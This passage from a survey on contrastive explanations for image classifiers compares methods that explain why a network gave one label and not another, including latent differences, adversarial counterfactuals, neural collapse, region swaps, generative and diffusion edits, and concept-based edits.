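| Longer bill in the same place | 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 0 | 1 |
| Longer bill, two pixels to the right | 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 0 | 5 |

Moving the bill changes four pixels even though the bird is the same, while lengthening it, which is the difference between the species, changes only one. In the last row, the bill has both moved and lengthened, and the subtraction doesn't show which differences come from which change. If the program first lines up the two bills at their left ends, only one pixel differs, and it represents the extra length. Even then, the program has found only a dark pixel, which a person has to recognise as the tip of a longer bill.

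Subtracting latent vectors avoids some of this, because a network may give a bird much the same vector wherever it is in the picture. But the result is a list of numbers without names. In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) imagine an explanation in which the names are known: a picture was labelled "building" because hidden neuron 41435, which usually responds to hubcaps, had a value of 0.32, and at 0.87 the label would have been "car". They also describe what researchers have found in real networks, where one neuron responded to many kinds of sports ball, but another responded to cats, foxes and cars, and some had no discernible meaning.

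The coordinates of the last hidden layer are also partly arbitrary. Suppose an engineer rotates every vector $h$ in that layer by a rotation matrix $Q$ and rotates the weight vector $w$ of each label in the same way. No score changes, because

$$(Qw)^{\top}(Qh)=w^{\top}Q^{\top}Q\,h=w^{\top}h .$$

If two samples differ by $(1,1)$, rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees can turn this difference into $(1.41,\,0)$. The samples then differ in one coordinate instead of two, yet the classifier gives every photograph the same label as before. The number of coordinates that differ therefore means little here, unlike in a loan application. A network's original coordinates may be special because most networks apply a function to each unit separately, but this doesn't guarantee that any of them corresponds to a word.

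Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, encounter the same ambiguity in a prototype network that represents each class by several directions in latent space. The score depends largely on the space these directions span, so training for accuracy alone does not give each direction a stable meaning. They add training terms that push each direction to respond to its own small area of the image.

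Relevance is easier to obtain than meaning. If $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the weight vectors for "downy" and "hairy", then the gap between the two scores changes from a sample $x$ to the query sample $q$ by

$$\sum_i (w_A-w_B)_i\,\big(g(q)_i-g(x)_i\big).$$

Each term is the exact contribution of one coordinate, and coordinates with equal weights for both labels contribute nothing, like the feature that the two centres shared. But the largest term still belongs to a coordinate like "unit 212", which has no obvious meaning to a reader.

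### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

Searching for the smallest change that flips the label guarantees relevance and passes the check. It can also produce an adversarial example, which is an input that someone has changed slightly, often invisibly, so that a classifier gets it wrong. Browne and Swift point out that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples solve the same problem:

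$$\arg\min_{x'}\; d(q,x') \quad\text{subject to}\quad h(x')=y',\quad y'\neq h(q).$$

Here $h$ is the classifier and $y'$ is the search's target label. For a loan application, the search may return a higher income, but for a photograph it usually returns a faint pattern of noise.

Some arithmetic shows why the search tends to return noise. Take an image of 784 pixels with brightness values from 0 to 1, and a classifier that adds up the pixels with weights of 0.1 or −0.1, whose score has to rise by 1.5. Changing every pixel by 0.02 in the helpful direction raises the score by $784\times 0.1\times 0.02\approx 1.57$, and nobody would notice the change. Turning 16 pixels from black to white, or the reverse where the weight is negative, raises it by 1.6 and might be visible as a stroke. The straight-line distance from the original image is 0.56 for the first change and 4 for the second, so the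 search returns the first. Real networks are not this simple, and researchers disagree about how much of the problem comes from small effects adding up.

Browne and Swift reject both reasons that Wachter and colleagues gave for why adversarial examples don't explain anything. The first was that adversarial methods use unsuitable distance measures, which spread tiny changes over many features. But other researchers have made networks mislabel most of the images they tried by changing only one pixel in each, and these minimal changes don't explain anything either. The second was that the changed images are not possible images. Browne and Swift reply that people make and manipulate images all the time, and that some adversarial images still fool classifiers after being printed and photographed with a poor camera.

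Their own answer is that the features have to mean something to the person, as income does and the redness of one pixel doesn't, though the two can't be distinguished mathematically. The feature doesn't have to be a good reason for the decision. If a hiring program would have chosen an applicant had they been of a different race, saying so explains the decision and gives the applicant grounds to reject it.

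Freiesleben objects to treating adversarial examples and counterfactuals as the same thing, because only adversarial examples have to be misclassified. A perfect classifier of handwritten digits would have no adversarial examples, but it would still have counterfactuals, such as a nine that looks very much like the three in the query sample.

Searching for the closest input with a different label gives very different results on tables and photographs, partly because the training photographs cover a tiny part of the space of possible images, and photographs of different classes are far apart within it. The closest input with another label is therefore likely to be in a region where the classifier has seen no examples and its labels are unreliable. Tables have fewer features, which depend on each other in simpler ways, and designers often constrain the search to keep the results realistic.

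Other work falls between these positions. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identify conditions under which popular methods of both kinds are equivalent, and derive limits on how much their results can differ in other cases. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020), a review, keeps the terms separate because the goals differ. An attacker, for instance, often wants to go far past the decision boundary so that the classifier is confidently wrong. Freiesleben thinks a definition should not depend on how someone intends to use the result.

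Freiesleben is right about the definition, but the objection does not refute Browne and Swift's main point. Someone has to recognise what the picture shows to know that its label is wrong, and a search that uses only the classifier and a distance measure cannot do this. Freiesleben agrees that the difference is semantic.

Recognisable features don't rule out deception either. In another of Freiesleben's examples, an applicant gets a loan by claiming two more pets than she has. The explanation "With two more pets, you would have got the loan" uses one familiar feature, describes a plausible applicant and passes the check. It meets all six requirements and is a good explanation, although the classifier it explains is a bad one.

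### An unrecognisable change may still be faithful

If a change that nobody can see flips the label, the classifier depends on whatever changed. Leaving that change out because users would not understand it could make the explanation less faithful.

How serious this is depends on why adversarial examples exist, which is still disputed. Freiesleben reports that Ilyas and colleagues found that adversarial examples exploit patterns in the training data that predict the label well but that people don't use. On this view, a faint texture might be one of the classifier's main reasons for answering "downy woodpecker", and an explanation that mentions only the bill would leave it out. Szegedy and colleagues suggested instead that adversarial examples lie in improbable regions that neither the training data nor the test data cover. In that case, the invisible change reveals a gap in what the classifier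 has learned but little about how it handles ordinary photographs, so the plausibility requirement should exclude it.

Choosing a meaningful difference is harder if the explanation must use the closest input with a different label, because the smallest change in pixel distance is usually invisible. A designer who prefers a visible change, such as a longer bill on a bird, has to accept a larger change than necessary or use a distance that counts invisible changes as large. The second option builds human perception into the explanation.

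Both answers can be correct, since lengthening the bill and adding noise may each flip the label. The user who is learning to identify woodpeckers needs the first answer. A developer deciding whether to trust the tool needs both, because the first alone would wrongly suggest that only the bill matters.

### An average of latent vectors may match no input

A toy network shows why a cluster centre in latent space may have no corresponding photograph. The network turns a number $x$ into the vector $g(x)=(x,\,x^2)$. The inputs −1 and 1 become $(-1,1)$ and $(1,1)$, whose average is $(0,1)$. Only the input 0 gives a vector whose first coordinate is 0, and that vector is $(0,0)$, so no input produces the average. The network's outputs lie on a curve, and an average of points on a curve is usually not on the curve. The same can happen in a real latent space, where the vectors of all possible images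 need not fill the space between them.

This is most likely when a class contains distinct groups. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five, so that aeroplanes and dogs, for example, shared a label. After training, the vectors for each merged label formed two subclusters that matched the original classes. The centre of "airplane & dog" lies between the aeroplanes and the dogs, where there is no reason to expect a picture. Male and female woodpeckers, or adults and young birds, might form similar subclusters within one species.

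If the program instead shows the real sample closest to the centre, that bird still differs from the centre in its own ways. The differences between it and the query sample therefore reflect both how the query differs from the group and what is peculiar to the displayed bird.

### What neural collapse does to latent differences

Research on how networks arrange their latent vectors gives another reason for caution about the last layer. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three types of network on seven image datasets and kept going after the networks labelled nearly all the training images correctly. They found four changes, which they call neural collapse:

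1. The last-layer vectors of each class gather at their mean.
2. The class means become equally far from the overall mean and form equal angles with each other, as wide as possible.
3. The weight vector of each label lines up with the mean of its class.
4. The network's decision comes to match the nearest-centre rule.

If the collapse were complete, every downy woodpecker in the training set would have the vector $\mu_A$ and every hairy woodpecker the vector $\mu_B$. The difference between any downy photograph and any hairy one would then be $\mu_A-\mu_B$, so a user who asked about one photograph would get an answer about the two species in general. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes such a network as giving each class a single code word, which does not preserve the information in the data.

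The arrangement of the means would also hide which foils are natural. With $C$ classes whose means all lie at a distance $\alpha$ from the overall mean, the cosine of the angle between any two is $-1/(C-1)$, so

$$\lVert\mu_A-\mu_B\rVert^2=2\alpha^2\left(1+\frac{1}{C-1}\right).$$

Under collapse, the means of every pair of classes would be equally far apart, so the mean for "downy woodpecker" would be exactly as far from the mean for "hairy woodpecker" as from the mean for "robin". Jia and colleagues argue that collapse also affects learned prototypes, by pulling all the prototypes of a class towards its mean until they highlight the same part of the bird. They make this argument to motivate their own method, and it describes a limit that training may not reach.

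One reason to expect a less extreme result in practice is that the user's photograph was not in the training set. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, found that training images often collapse but test images do not. Galanti and colleagues reported that collapse does carry over to test images. Hui and colleagues reply that those results don't meet their stricter definition, which requires test images to collapse fully with enough training, even if the training set is small. If they are right, a new photograph still has its own position in latent space while the stored ones nearly coincide, so the choice of "nearest" downy woodpecker depends on tiny distances between the stored samples.

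The other reason is that those tiny distances still contain information. Yang and colleagues took the network they had trained on five labels and recovered the ten original classes by looking for clusters within each label. A simple classifier trained on the recovered classes got more than 93% of the test images right, about as many as a network trained on all ten labels from the start. The subclusters persisted after 1,000 passes through the training data. A program could therefore magnify the remaining differences within a class, although they would barely affect an ordinary distance.

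Earlier layers keep more of what distinguishes one photograph from another, but a designer may have to use an earlier layer than expected. *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks* (Parker, Onal et al., 2023) measured collapse layer by layer in three networks on five datasets. Collapse generally increased with depth, but variation within classes fell mostly in the shallower layers and then levelled off, while the angles between class means kept widening. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, variation within classes did not clearly fall during training.

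Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026), in *Topological Neural Collapse*, did find one on CIFAR-100, using ten training runs of a fully connected network with six hidden layers. On all four of their datasets, variation within classes fell with both depth and training. In the last hidden layer, disagreement with the nearest-centre rule fell from about 90% of the training images to less than 0.1%. By then, between 24% and 56% of the units in that layer, depending on the dataset, were inactive for every training image of a typical class. Most of these units were active for some other class, so many coordinates of a latent difference probably reflect little more than which classes the examples belong to. *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) derives a steady proportional fall from layer to layer, with no levelling off, for networks without nonlinear functions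 between their layers.

A difference found in an earlier layer needs the check more than one found in the last layer, because later layers may discard it before it can affect the label. Parker and colleagues also measured how well the nearest class mean in each layer predicted the network's final label. For simple images such as handwritten digits, it already matched in the shallower layers, but for CIFAR-100 it matched only in the last ones. A layer that still encodes the length of a particular bird's bill will also encode its perch and the light, and which of these affect the label may depend on later layers.

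## Can the difference be shown in the image itself?

A program can show the woodpecker user a difference by editing their photograph and pointing out what changed. It can copy in a region from a real photograph of a hairy woodpecker, or redraw part of the picture with a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic images. Either way, it keeps editing until the classifier's label changes or is about to change.

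### Copying regions from a photograph of the foil

The first approach goes back to *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019). The method swaps latent vectors, not pixels. Many image classifiers turn a picture into a grid of latent vectors, each of which mainly describes one part of it. The network in the paper's bird experiments, which distinguishes 200 species, has a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Let $g(q)_i$ be the vector in cell $i$ of the query sample, and $g(x)_j$ the vector in cell $j$ of a photograph $x$ that the classifier gives the foil label. The edited grid is

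$$g^*_i=(1-a_i)\,g(q)_i+a_i\,g(x)_{\pi(i)},$$

where $a_i$ is 1 if the program replaces cell $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $\pi(i)$ is the cell that supplies the replacement. The aim is to replace as few cells as possible. There are too many combinations to try them all, so the program makes one swap at a time:

1. Replace one cell of the query sample with one cell of the foil photograph, and let the rest of the network compute the foil's probability.
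2. Undo the swap and do the same for every other pair of cells, which makes $49\times49=2{,}401$ trials.
3. Keep the swap that gives the foil the highest probability.
4. Stop if the foil is now more probable than the original label. Otherwise, look for the next swap among the remaining cells.

Like NICE, this search never undoes an earlier choice, so it may make more swaps than necessary. It averaged 2.67 swaps for handwritten digits. For birds, it averaged 5.3 with a foil species that had similar features and 7.4 with a random one.

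Goyal and colleagues also checked how much the first swap depends on the foil. The program chose the same cell of the query sample 78% of the time when they used a different photograph of the same foil species, but only 42% of the time when they used a different foil species, as expected from the difference condition.

The method can also help explain a classifier's mistakes. In one case, the classifier labelled a red-winged blackbird "bronzed cowbird". With the correct species as the foil, the program copied a red wing patch from another photograph. The bird's own patch was hard to see in the original picture, which probably explains the error.

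Other swaps make little sense, such as one that replaced the query bird's head with the foil bird's long legs. Although 97% of the chosen regions lay on the birds, only 20% of the swaps replaced a body part with the same part of the other bird.

The picture the user sees is also only an illustration, which the program pastes together after the search. The classifier gave the foil label to the edited grid, but it might not give that label to the composite, which may have visible seams or a head at the wrong angle. Each latent vector can also contain information from well outside its own cell, so a swap that seems to copy the bill may also copy something about the head or the background.

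### Making the swapped parts match

Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Making Heads or Tails*, add a term that favours swaps between corresponding parts. A second network, which learned from pictures without labels, gives each cell another vector. If $u_i$ is this vector for cell $i$ of the query sample and $v_j$ for cell $j$ of the foil photograph, the estimated probability that the two cells match is

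$$m_{ij}=\frac{\exp(u_i\cdot v_j/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(u_i\cdot v_k/\tau)}.$$

A small $\tau$ concentrates the probability on the most similar cells. The program then chooses the swap with the highest $\log p_B+\lambda\log m_{ij}$, where $p_B$ is the foil's probability after the swap and $\lambda=0.4$ is the weight on the matching term.

Suppose replacing a wing with a head would raise the foil's probability to 0.6, while replacing one bill with another would raise it to only 0.4. Goyal and colleagues' search would choose the head. If the match probability is 0.01 for the wing and head and 0.5 for the two bills, the new scores are about −2.35 for the head and −1.19 for the bill, so the program chooses the bill.

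The classifier's own vectors were poor for matching parts. They separate one kind of bill from another, which helps in telling species apart but not in recognising that both are bills. With these vectors, 10.1% of swaps matched the same part, compared with 22.0% for the second network. A detector trained on labelled body parts did hardly better than the second network, at 22.2%.

The other change is to search several photographs of the foil species, which gives the program more bills to choose from. To save time, it first keeps only the 10% of cell pairs that match best. The table shows the effect of each change on the bird photographs.

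| Version | Swaps that match the same part | Average number of swaps | Time per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues' search | 8.3% | 5.5 | 0.81 s |
| With matching | 22.0% | 6.8 | 1.02 s |
| With several foil photographs | 13.8% | 3.5 | 9.98 s |
| With both | 36.0% | 3.8 | 10.82 s |
| With both, after discarding poor matches | 35.3% | 3.9 | 1.15 s |

Matching alone makes explanations longer, because the program has to pass over some swaps that would have changed the label sooner. The extra photographs more than make up for this on birds, though not on a dataset of dogs, where the full method needed slightly more swaps than the original search. Even on birds, nearly two thirds of the swaps still failed the matching test. (The test also counts a swap as a failure if its cells contain none of the marked body parts.)

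*Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Zhang, Yin and Lee, 2025) describes a more recent method that uses a separate program to outline the bird or dog in each photograph and ignores all cells outside the outline. It searches the remaining cells starting with those that contributed most to the original label. The gains over Vandenhende and colleagues' method were small. With the same type of network, 36.5% of the swaps on bird photographs matched the same part instead of 35.3%, and the average number of swaps fell from 3.9 to 3.8. The main benefit is speed, as ordering and filtering the cells roughly halved the total computing time in one comparison.

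Zhang and colleagues argue that swaps in the background confuse people, which is probably true. But if a classifier labels an image "downy woodpecker" because of a bird feeder, the explanation should include the background. A search that can only edit the bird would find some change that flips the label, and the user would never learn about the feeder. Vandenhende and colleagues' matching term creates a milder version of the same problem, since a feeder has no counterpart in a photograph without one.

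### Subtracting one explanation from another

It would take less work to use existing methods that map how much each region of a picture contributed to a label. A program could compute one map for "downy woodpecker" and one for "hairy woodpecker", then subtract one from the other. Feghahati, Shelton and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits in *CDeepEx* (2020), using three well-known mapping methods, including LIME.

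For each image, they multiplied the foil's map by 400 weights, from 0.005 to 2, before subtracting it. They applied each result to the image, kept those that made the given label less probable and the foil more probable, and averaged them to produce the final explanation. For "why 5 and not 6?", the LIME version marked the gap that would have to close, but also many irrelevant changes. For "why 3 and not 8?", they considered none of the subtracted maps correct. This evidence is fairly weak because they judged the maps by eye and were comparing them with their own method.

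A small example shows one way in which subtraction can fail. Suppose an image has two pixels, the stem of a digit ($x_1=1$) and the gap at the top of a four ($x_2=0$), and the classifier computes the scores

$$s_4=2x_1,\qquad s_9=2x_1+3x_2-1.$$

The scores for "4" and "9" are 2 and 1, so the label is "4". Filling the gap would change the scores to 2 and 4, and the label to "9". A common kind of map multiplies each pixel's value by its weight. The maps for "4" and "9" both give the stem a contribution of 2 and the gap a contribution of 0, so subtracting one from the other gives zero in both places. The difference therefore doesn't show that filling the gap would change the label.

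Subtracting the weights instead of the contributions would correctly give 0 for the stem and 3 for the gap. So subtraction can work for a linear classifier if the maps show weights. In a deep network, however, the effect of a pixel changes as the rest of the image changes, so a map computed for the original image may no longer be accurate near the decision boundary.

Vandenhende and colleagues report results for SCOUT, a related method that combines maps for the two labels to find one region in each photograph. SCOUT did about as well as the first swap of Goyal and colleagues' search with an older network, but with a newer one it chose the same body part in both birds only 4.4% of the time. The search did so 11.5% of the time, and the version with matching and several foil photographs did so 36.1% of the time.

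### Drawing the closest ambiguous image

The alternative that Feghahati and colleagues propose, also called CDeepEx, searches for a new image. It uses a generator $G$, a network that turns a vector $z$ into a picture. These vectors form a latent space of their own, separate from the classifier's. If $A$ is the given label and $B$ the foil, the method works as follows:

1. Find a vector $z_0$ for which $G(z_0)$ looks like the query sample. Some generators come with an encoder that does this directly. For others, the program starts from a random vector and adjusts it step by step.
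2. Record what the generator failed to reproduce, $r=q-G(z_0)$. Adding $r$ back gives exactly the original picture.
3. Find the vector closest to $z_0$ whose picture, $x_z=G(z)+r$, makes the classifier consider $A$ and $B$ equally likely and every other label less so.
4. Show the difference between this picture and the original, with one colour for what the edit adds and another for what it removes.

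Step 3 is an optimisation problem:

$$\min_z \lVert z-z_0\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \log p_A(x_z)=\log p_B(x_z),\qquad \log p_A(x_z)-\log p_C(x_z)\ge\varepsilon \ \text{ for every other label } C.$$

An earlier method, xGEMs, leaves out the condition on the other labels, and its search typically ended at a picture in which $A$ and $B$ tied but a third label was more probable than either. A user who asked about a nine might then get an edit toward some other digit. With the condition included, the explanation for "why 4 and not 9?" was that the top of the four is open.

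The resulting picture lies on the decision boundary and would need a slight further change to get the foil label, so it is not quite a counterfactual.

The edit depends on what the classifier has learned about the digit eight, not only on what the generator has learned. Feghahati and colleagues tested this by using the same generator to explain four stages of a classifier that was at first trained without eights. As its accuracy on eights rose from 0% to 99%, the answers to "why not 8?" came to look more like an eight. Since the generator stayed the same, the change must have come from the classifier.

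In another test, every eight in the training data had a small grey square added to its top left corner. The classifier learned to rely on the square. It recognised only 5% of eights without it and labelled 77% of other digits "8" when they had it. To explain "why not 8?", CDeepEx drew a square in the corner, while the other methods tested did not reveal the bias. This is a better test than most because the correct answer was known in advance.

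### The hair-colour classifier

The paper's best-known example is less convincing. Feghahati and colleagues trained a classifier to label photographs of faces as "blonde female", "dark-haired female" or "dark-haired male", and it was right 95% of the time. When they asked why it had not labelled a dark-haired woman as blonde, CDeepEx mainly changed her eyes, and they concluded that the classifier had learned eye colour instead of hair colour.

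To check this, they lightened the eyes by hand in ten steps. They report that this changes the label to "blonde", but their charts show no change of label. The probability of "dark-haired female" stays between 0.91 and 0.94, and that of "blonde female" between 0.04 and 0.08. Lightening the eyes does seem to affect the classifier a little, in the direction CDeepEx suggested, whereas xGEMs wrongly suggested darkening them. Nobody changed the hair for comparison, so we cannot tell whether the eyes or the hair matter more.

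### Editing with diffusion models

Most recent work uses diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into pictures by removing a little of it at a time. DiME (2022) was the first method to use one for counterfactuals. It adds enough noise to the query sample to make the details changeable without losing the picture. It then removes the noise step by step, at each step nudging the picture towards the foil label while penalising departures from the original.

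The classifier learned from clean pictures, so its reaction to a noisy one is unreliable. DiME therefore runs a second round of noise removal at every step to produce a clean version for the classifier, which makes it very slow. DiME also tends to change parts of the picture that have nothing to do with the label. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and Sadlej, 2024) addresses the second problem with RCSB, a method that can edit only a region chosen beforehand.

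At each step, *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) finds the pixels to which the classifier is most sensitive, usually 5% or 10% of the picture, and edits only those. It also estimates the clean picture in a single step, which makes it more than 30 times faster than DiME. Without the restriction on which pixels could change, equally strong nudges still flipped every label, but the pictures had visible flaws.

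*FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, August 2026) is the newest of these methods. It keeps the noise at one medium level and makes up to 15 small changes. It uses a different kind of generator, which predicts the clean picture at each step. Regions that the program has started to edit stay open to further changes, so that it can finish a half-drawn smile. It stops as soon as the foil's probability reaches 85%. It took just over six minutes to produce 1,000 explanations, about a third of MaskDiME's time.

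The table shows results for adding or removing a smile in photographs of faces. Realism is a standard score that compares the edited pictures with real ones as a group, and lower is better. The last column gives the average number of facial attributes that changed.

| Method | Labels flipped | Realism | Attributes changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 97.2% | 3.17 | 3.72 |
| RCSB | 99.8% | 2.98 | 2.24 |
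| MaskDiME | 100% | 0.71 | 2.78 |
| FiRe | 100% | 0.69 | 1.71 |

Nearly all the methods flip nearly all the labels. FiRe's pictures are hardly more realistic than MaskDiME's here, but they change fewer other things about the face, partly because FiRe stops early. In a test on larger pictures of faces, letting FiRe continue raised the average number of changed attributes from 1.22 to 1.42 and made the pictures less realistic.

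Other subjects are harder. On three pairs of similar animals, such as sorrel horses and zebras, DiME never flipped the label, while MaskDiME flipped it at least 99.7% of the time. RCSB's edited pictures were more realistic than MaskDiME's for all three pairs. MaskDiME also flipped every decision of a driving classifier that chose between "forward" and "slow down", in some cases by changing the colour of a traffic light. FiRe's hardest test was to remove pacemakers from chest X-rays, since a classifier can use a pacemaker as a shortcut. FiRe flipped every label and kept the X-rays closer to the originals than its competitors did, though Zeng and colleagues do not claim that this extends to medical images in general.

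These results come from the developers' own tests, and the two 2026 methods share most of their developers. Guo and colleagues also note that there are no correct answers to compare the edits with, and that realism scores may be biased when most of a picture stays the same. The face, X-ray and driving tests involve only two labels, so they don't test whether an edit keeps to the user's foil when many species are possible.

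The designer also partly chooses the size of the edited region. FiRe uses the most sensitive 5% of the picture for smiles, 12% for age and 20% for pacemakers. An edit that stays close to the mouth is therefore weaker evidence that only the mouth matters than it appears.

### Real parts or generated ones

A swap shows the woodpecker user bills from two real birds, so the user can look at the whole foil photograph and judge whether its bill is typical. But the composite may look broken, and the program can only use parts that appear in its photographs at a suitable angle.

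A generated edit can lengthen the bird's existing bill, at the right angle and in the right light. This comes much closer to changing one thing and leaving the rest alone. However, the edit can only show changes the generator can draw. If the classifier relied on a photographer's watermark and the generator had never learned to draw one, the edit would have to change the label in some other way or fail.

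The generator can also leave its own traces in the image. When Feghahati and colleagues used a generator trained on a different collection of faces, all cropped to an oval, a faint oval appeared in the explanations. FiRe also needs a new generator for each dataset, and training took between 8.5 and 20.4 hours on four processors. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) builds the classifier into the generator and lets users switch named features on and off. This gives users more control, but it seems to require a specially built classifier, so it would not help someone with questions about an existing one.

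Even in a realistic picture, a longer bill may come with faint changes, like those in an adversarial example, that caused most of the shift in the classifier's output. Undoing every change except the longer bill and running the classifier again would show whether the bill alone is enough to change the classification.

### Looking for other edits

Even when lengthening the bill flips the label, a different edit might flip it too. Feghahati and colleagues note that an edit that makes no sense to a person reveals a problem with the classifier, but a sensible edit doesn't rule out other faults. The woodpecker tool might respond to both the bill and the feeder.

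Running the program again with different random noise may not find many alternatives. Guo and colleagues ran each method five times per picture and measured how much the results differed. On a standard scale of visual difference, MaskDiME scored 0.04 and DiME 0.21. The researchers plausibly attribute much of DiME's variety to irrelevant changes in the background. But a method that edits only the most sensitive pixels will tend to edit the same place each time, even if a change elsewhere would also work.

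Choosing the region deliberately is more informative. Sobieski and colleagues let users mark the part of the picture that may change, so the woodpecker user could allow changes only to the bill, then only to the background. If both edits flip the label, changing either region alone is enough. If the program finds no edit to the background that flips the label, that is some evidence that the background does not matter, but not proof, because the generator may be unable to draw an edit that would.

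## Can the difference be named in concepts or words?

An edited photograph can show the woodpecker user a longer bill, but the user still has to notice it and put it into words. A program could instead print a short list of differences, such as "longer bill, no feeder", but it needs names for the things that can differ. People can supply these names by annotating photographs, researchers can attach them to directions in latent space, or a language model can write them. However, a list can correctly describe how two photographs differ without naming anything that affects the classifier.

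### Pricing edits to a list of concepts

*Conceptual Edits as Counterfactual Explanations* (Filandrianos, Thomas and colleagues, 2022) describes each sample by a set of concepts, such as "bed", "person" and "laptop". The concepts belong to a hierarchy. For example, "cat" and "dog" could both be under "mammal", which is under "animal". For photographs, the hierarchy comes from WordNet, a database of English words.

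The size of a change from one concept to another is the number of steps between them in the hierarchy. Going from "cat" up to "mammal" and down to "dog" takes 2 steps, while going from "cat" to "ant" takes 4. An insertion starts from the top of the hierarchy, so adding a cat takes 3 steps, but adding an unspecified animal takes 1. A deletion takes the same steps in reverse.

Suppose a hierarchy of bird concepts has "bill" and "perch" just below the top, with "short bill" and "long bill" under "bill", and "branch" and "feeder" under "perch".

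| Photograph | Concepts | Cheapest edits from the query sample | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query sample, labelled "downy" | short bill, branch | | |
| First "hairy" photograph | long bill, branch | short bill → long bill | 2 |
| Second "hairy" photograph | long bill, feeder | short bill → long bill, branch → feeder | 4 |

Deleting the short bill and inserting a long one has a total weight of 4, while replacing one with the other has a weight of 2, so the program picks the replacement. The weights therefore favour comparisons between corresponding parts.

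The program then divides the cost by how much the classifier's output changes between the two photographs. If the output changes by 0.8 for the first "hairy" photograph and 0.9 for the second, the results are 2.5 and about 4.4. The program chooses the lower result, so the answer is "a long bill instead of a short one".

The program looks for the shortest path through the dataset to any sample with the foil label, so the path can also pass through other samples. One path from "bedroom" to "computer room" first added a person, then two more people and two laptops.

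Filandrianos and colleagues also pool the edits for a group of samples. For each concept, they count how often the edits insert it, subtract how often they remove it, and divide by the number of samples. They tested this on computer-generated pictures of blocks, where the large cube in one class was always grey during training. The most frequent insertions for that class were "grey", "grey large cube" and "grey large object", so the method found the bias.

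In a test on real photographs, the edits towards "computer room" often added people but never computers. Most of the photographs the classifier had labelled "computer room" showed people working in rooms that looked like laboratories, with no computers.

This is a useful clue, but it comes from comparing existing photographs. In one example, the annotations for a bedroom and a picture labelled "veterinarian's office" differed only by a cat. Nobody added a cat to the bedroom picture and reran the classifier, and the two rooms may have differed in ways the annotators did not record. Unrecorded differences are less of a concern with the blocks, because the annotations list the shape, size, material and colour of every block.

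The method also needs annotated data, which are scarce in many fields. Filandrianos and colleagues suggest using object detectors to produce the annotations or, in fields such as medicine, paying experts to provide them.

### Near misses in logical rules

The difference is certain to matter if the classifier is itself a readable rule. Inductive logic programming learns such rules from examples and background facts. In Rabold, Siebers and Schmid (2021), *Generating Contrastive Explanations for Inductive Logic Programming*, the main example is a rule for grandfathers:

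$$\text{grandfather}(A,B)\leftarrow \text{male}(A),\ \text{parent}(A,C),\ \text{parent}(C,B).$$

Ian is Kate's grandfather because he is male and a parent of Tom, who is a parent of Kate. To explain this, the program looks for a near miss, a case that almost fits the rule:

1. Replace a condition with its semantic opposite, here "male" with "female".
2. Search the family tree for people who satisfy the changed rule but not the original one.
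3. Rank the results by how many people differ from the original case.

The closest result is Jodie, the female parent of Tom. She is not Kate's grandfather because she is not male. Replacing "parent" with "child" in both places gives Mat, who is Ian's grandson. He is a more distant miss because two of the three people in the rule have changed.

The program uses opposites because a plain negation can be too vague. If blocks can be small, medium or large, the user can't tell from "not large" which size to imagine. A designer has to list the opposites in advance.

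The ranking of near misses matters as much as the replacement. Under one rule for arches, two pillars must support a wedge-shaped roof without touching each other. In the closest near miss, the pillars touch and everything else is the same. In a more distant one, the pillars touch and the roof is a brick instead of a wedge, so a learner cannot tell from this example alone which fault disqualifies it.

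Rabold and colleagues asked 73 people to rate how helpful they found different explanations of the concepts "grandfather" and "arch" on a scale from 1 to 5. For understanding what a concept excludes, near misses scored 4.30 for grandfathers and 3.95 for arches, higher than rules or ordinary examples. For understanding the general concept, near misses scored 2.93 and 2.70, well below rules and ordinary examples. The ratings do not measure what people learned from the explanations.

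An image network has no condition called "bill" that a program could replace with its opposite. Researchers first have to find something in the latent space that corresponds to the word.

### Adding a concept to a latent vector

Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2021), in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, use examples to match concepts to directions in latent space. To learn "stripes", they take 100 pictures with stripes and 100 without, and train a linear classifier to separate their latent vectors. The concept vector for stripes is the direction perpendicular to the linear classifier's boundary. They repeat this for 170 concepts and keep the 168 that the linear classifiers can recognise well enough.

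The program then looks for a mixture of concepts that would correct a mistake. Let $g(q)$ be the query sample's latent vector, $t$ the rest of the network, $c_i$ the vector for concept $i$, and $y'$ the desired label. The program chooses the amounts $w_i$ that minimise

$$\ell\Big(y',\;t\big(g(q)+\textstyle\sum_i w_i c_i\big)\Big)+\alpha\lVert w\rVert_1+\beta\lVert w\rVert_2 .$$

The loss $\ell$ is small when the network gives the desired label, and the other terms keep the changes few and small. When the network labelled a zebra "African hunting dog", the answer was to add stripes and remove polka dots. Abid and colleagues use the correct label as $y'$, but a user could use a foil instead.

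The program also limits each amount so that it cannot add a concept the picture already contains, remove one that is absent, or add more of a concept than the strongest example contained. A simpler version without these limits suggested adding water to a picture of a dog that already had water in it.

To test the method, Abid and colleagues trained 20 networks with known biases. In one, every training picture of a dog contained snow, so the network tended to mislabel dogs without snow. On average across the 20 networks, the planted concept was among the method's top three concepts for 95% of the mislabelled pictures, compared with 2% for randomly chosen concepts.

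The control is more important than the high score because it is good evidence that the named concepts reflect the classifier. Abid and colleagues ran the program on the same pictures with a network that had no planted bias, and the concept reached the top three only 4% of the time. The pictures lacked snow in both cases, so a method that only described them would have returned snow for both networks.

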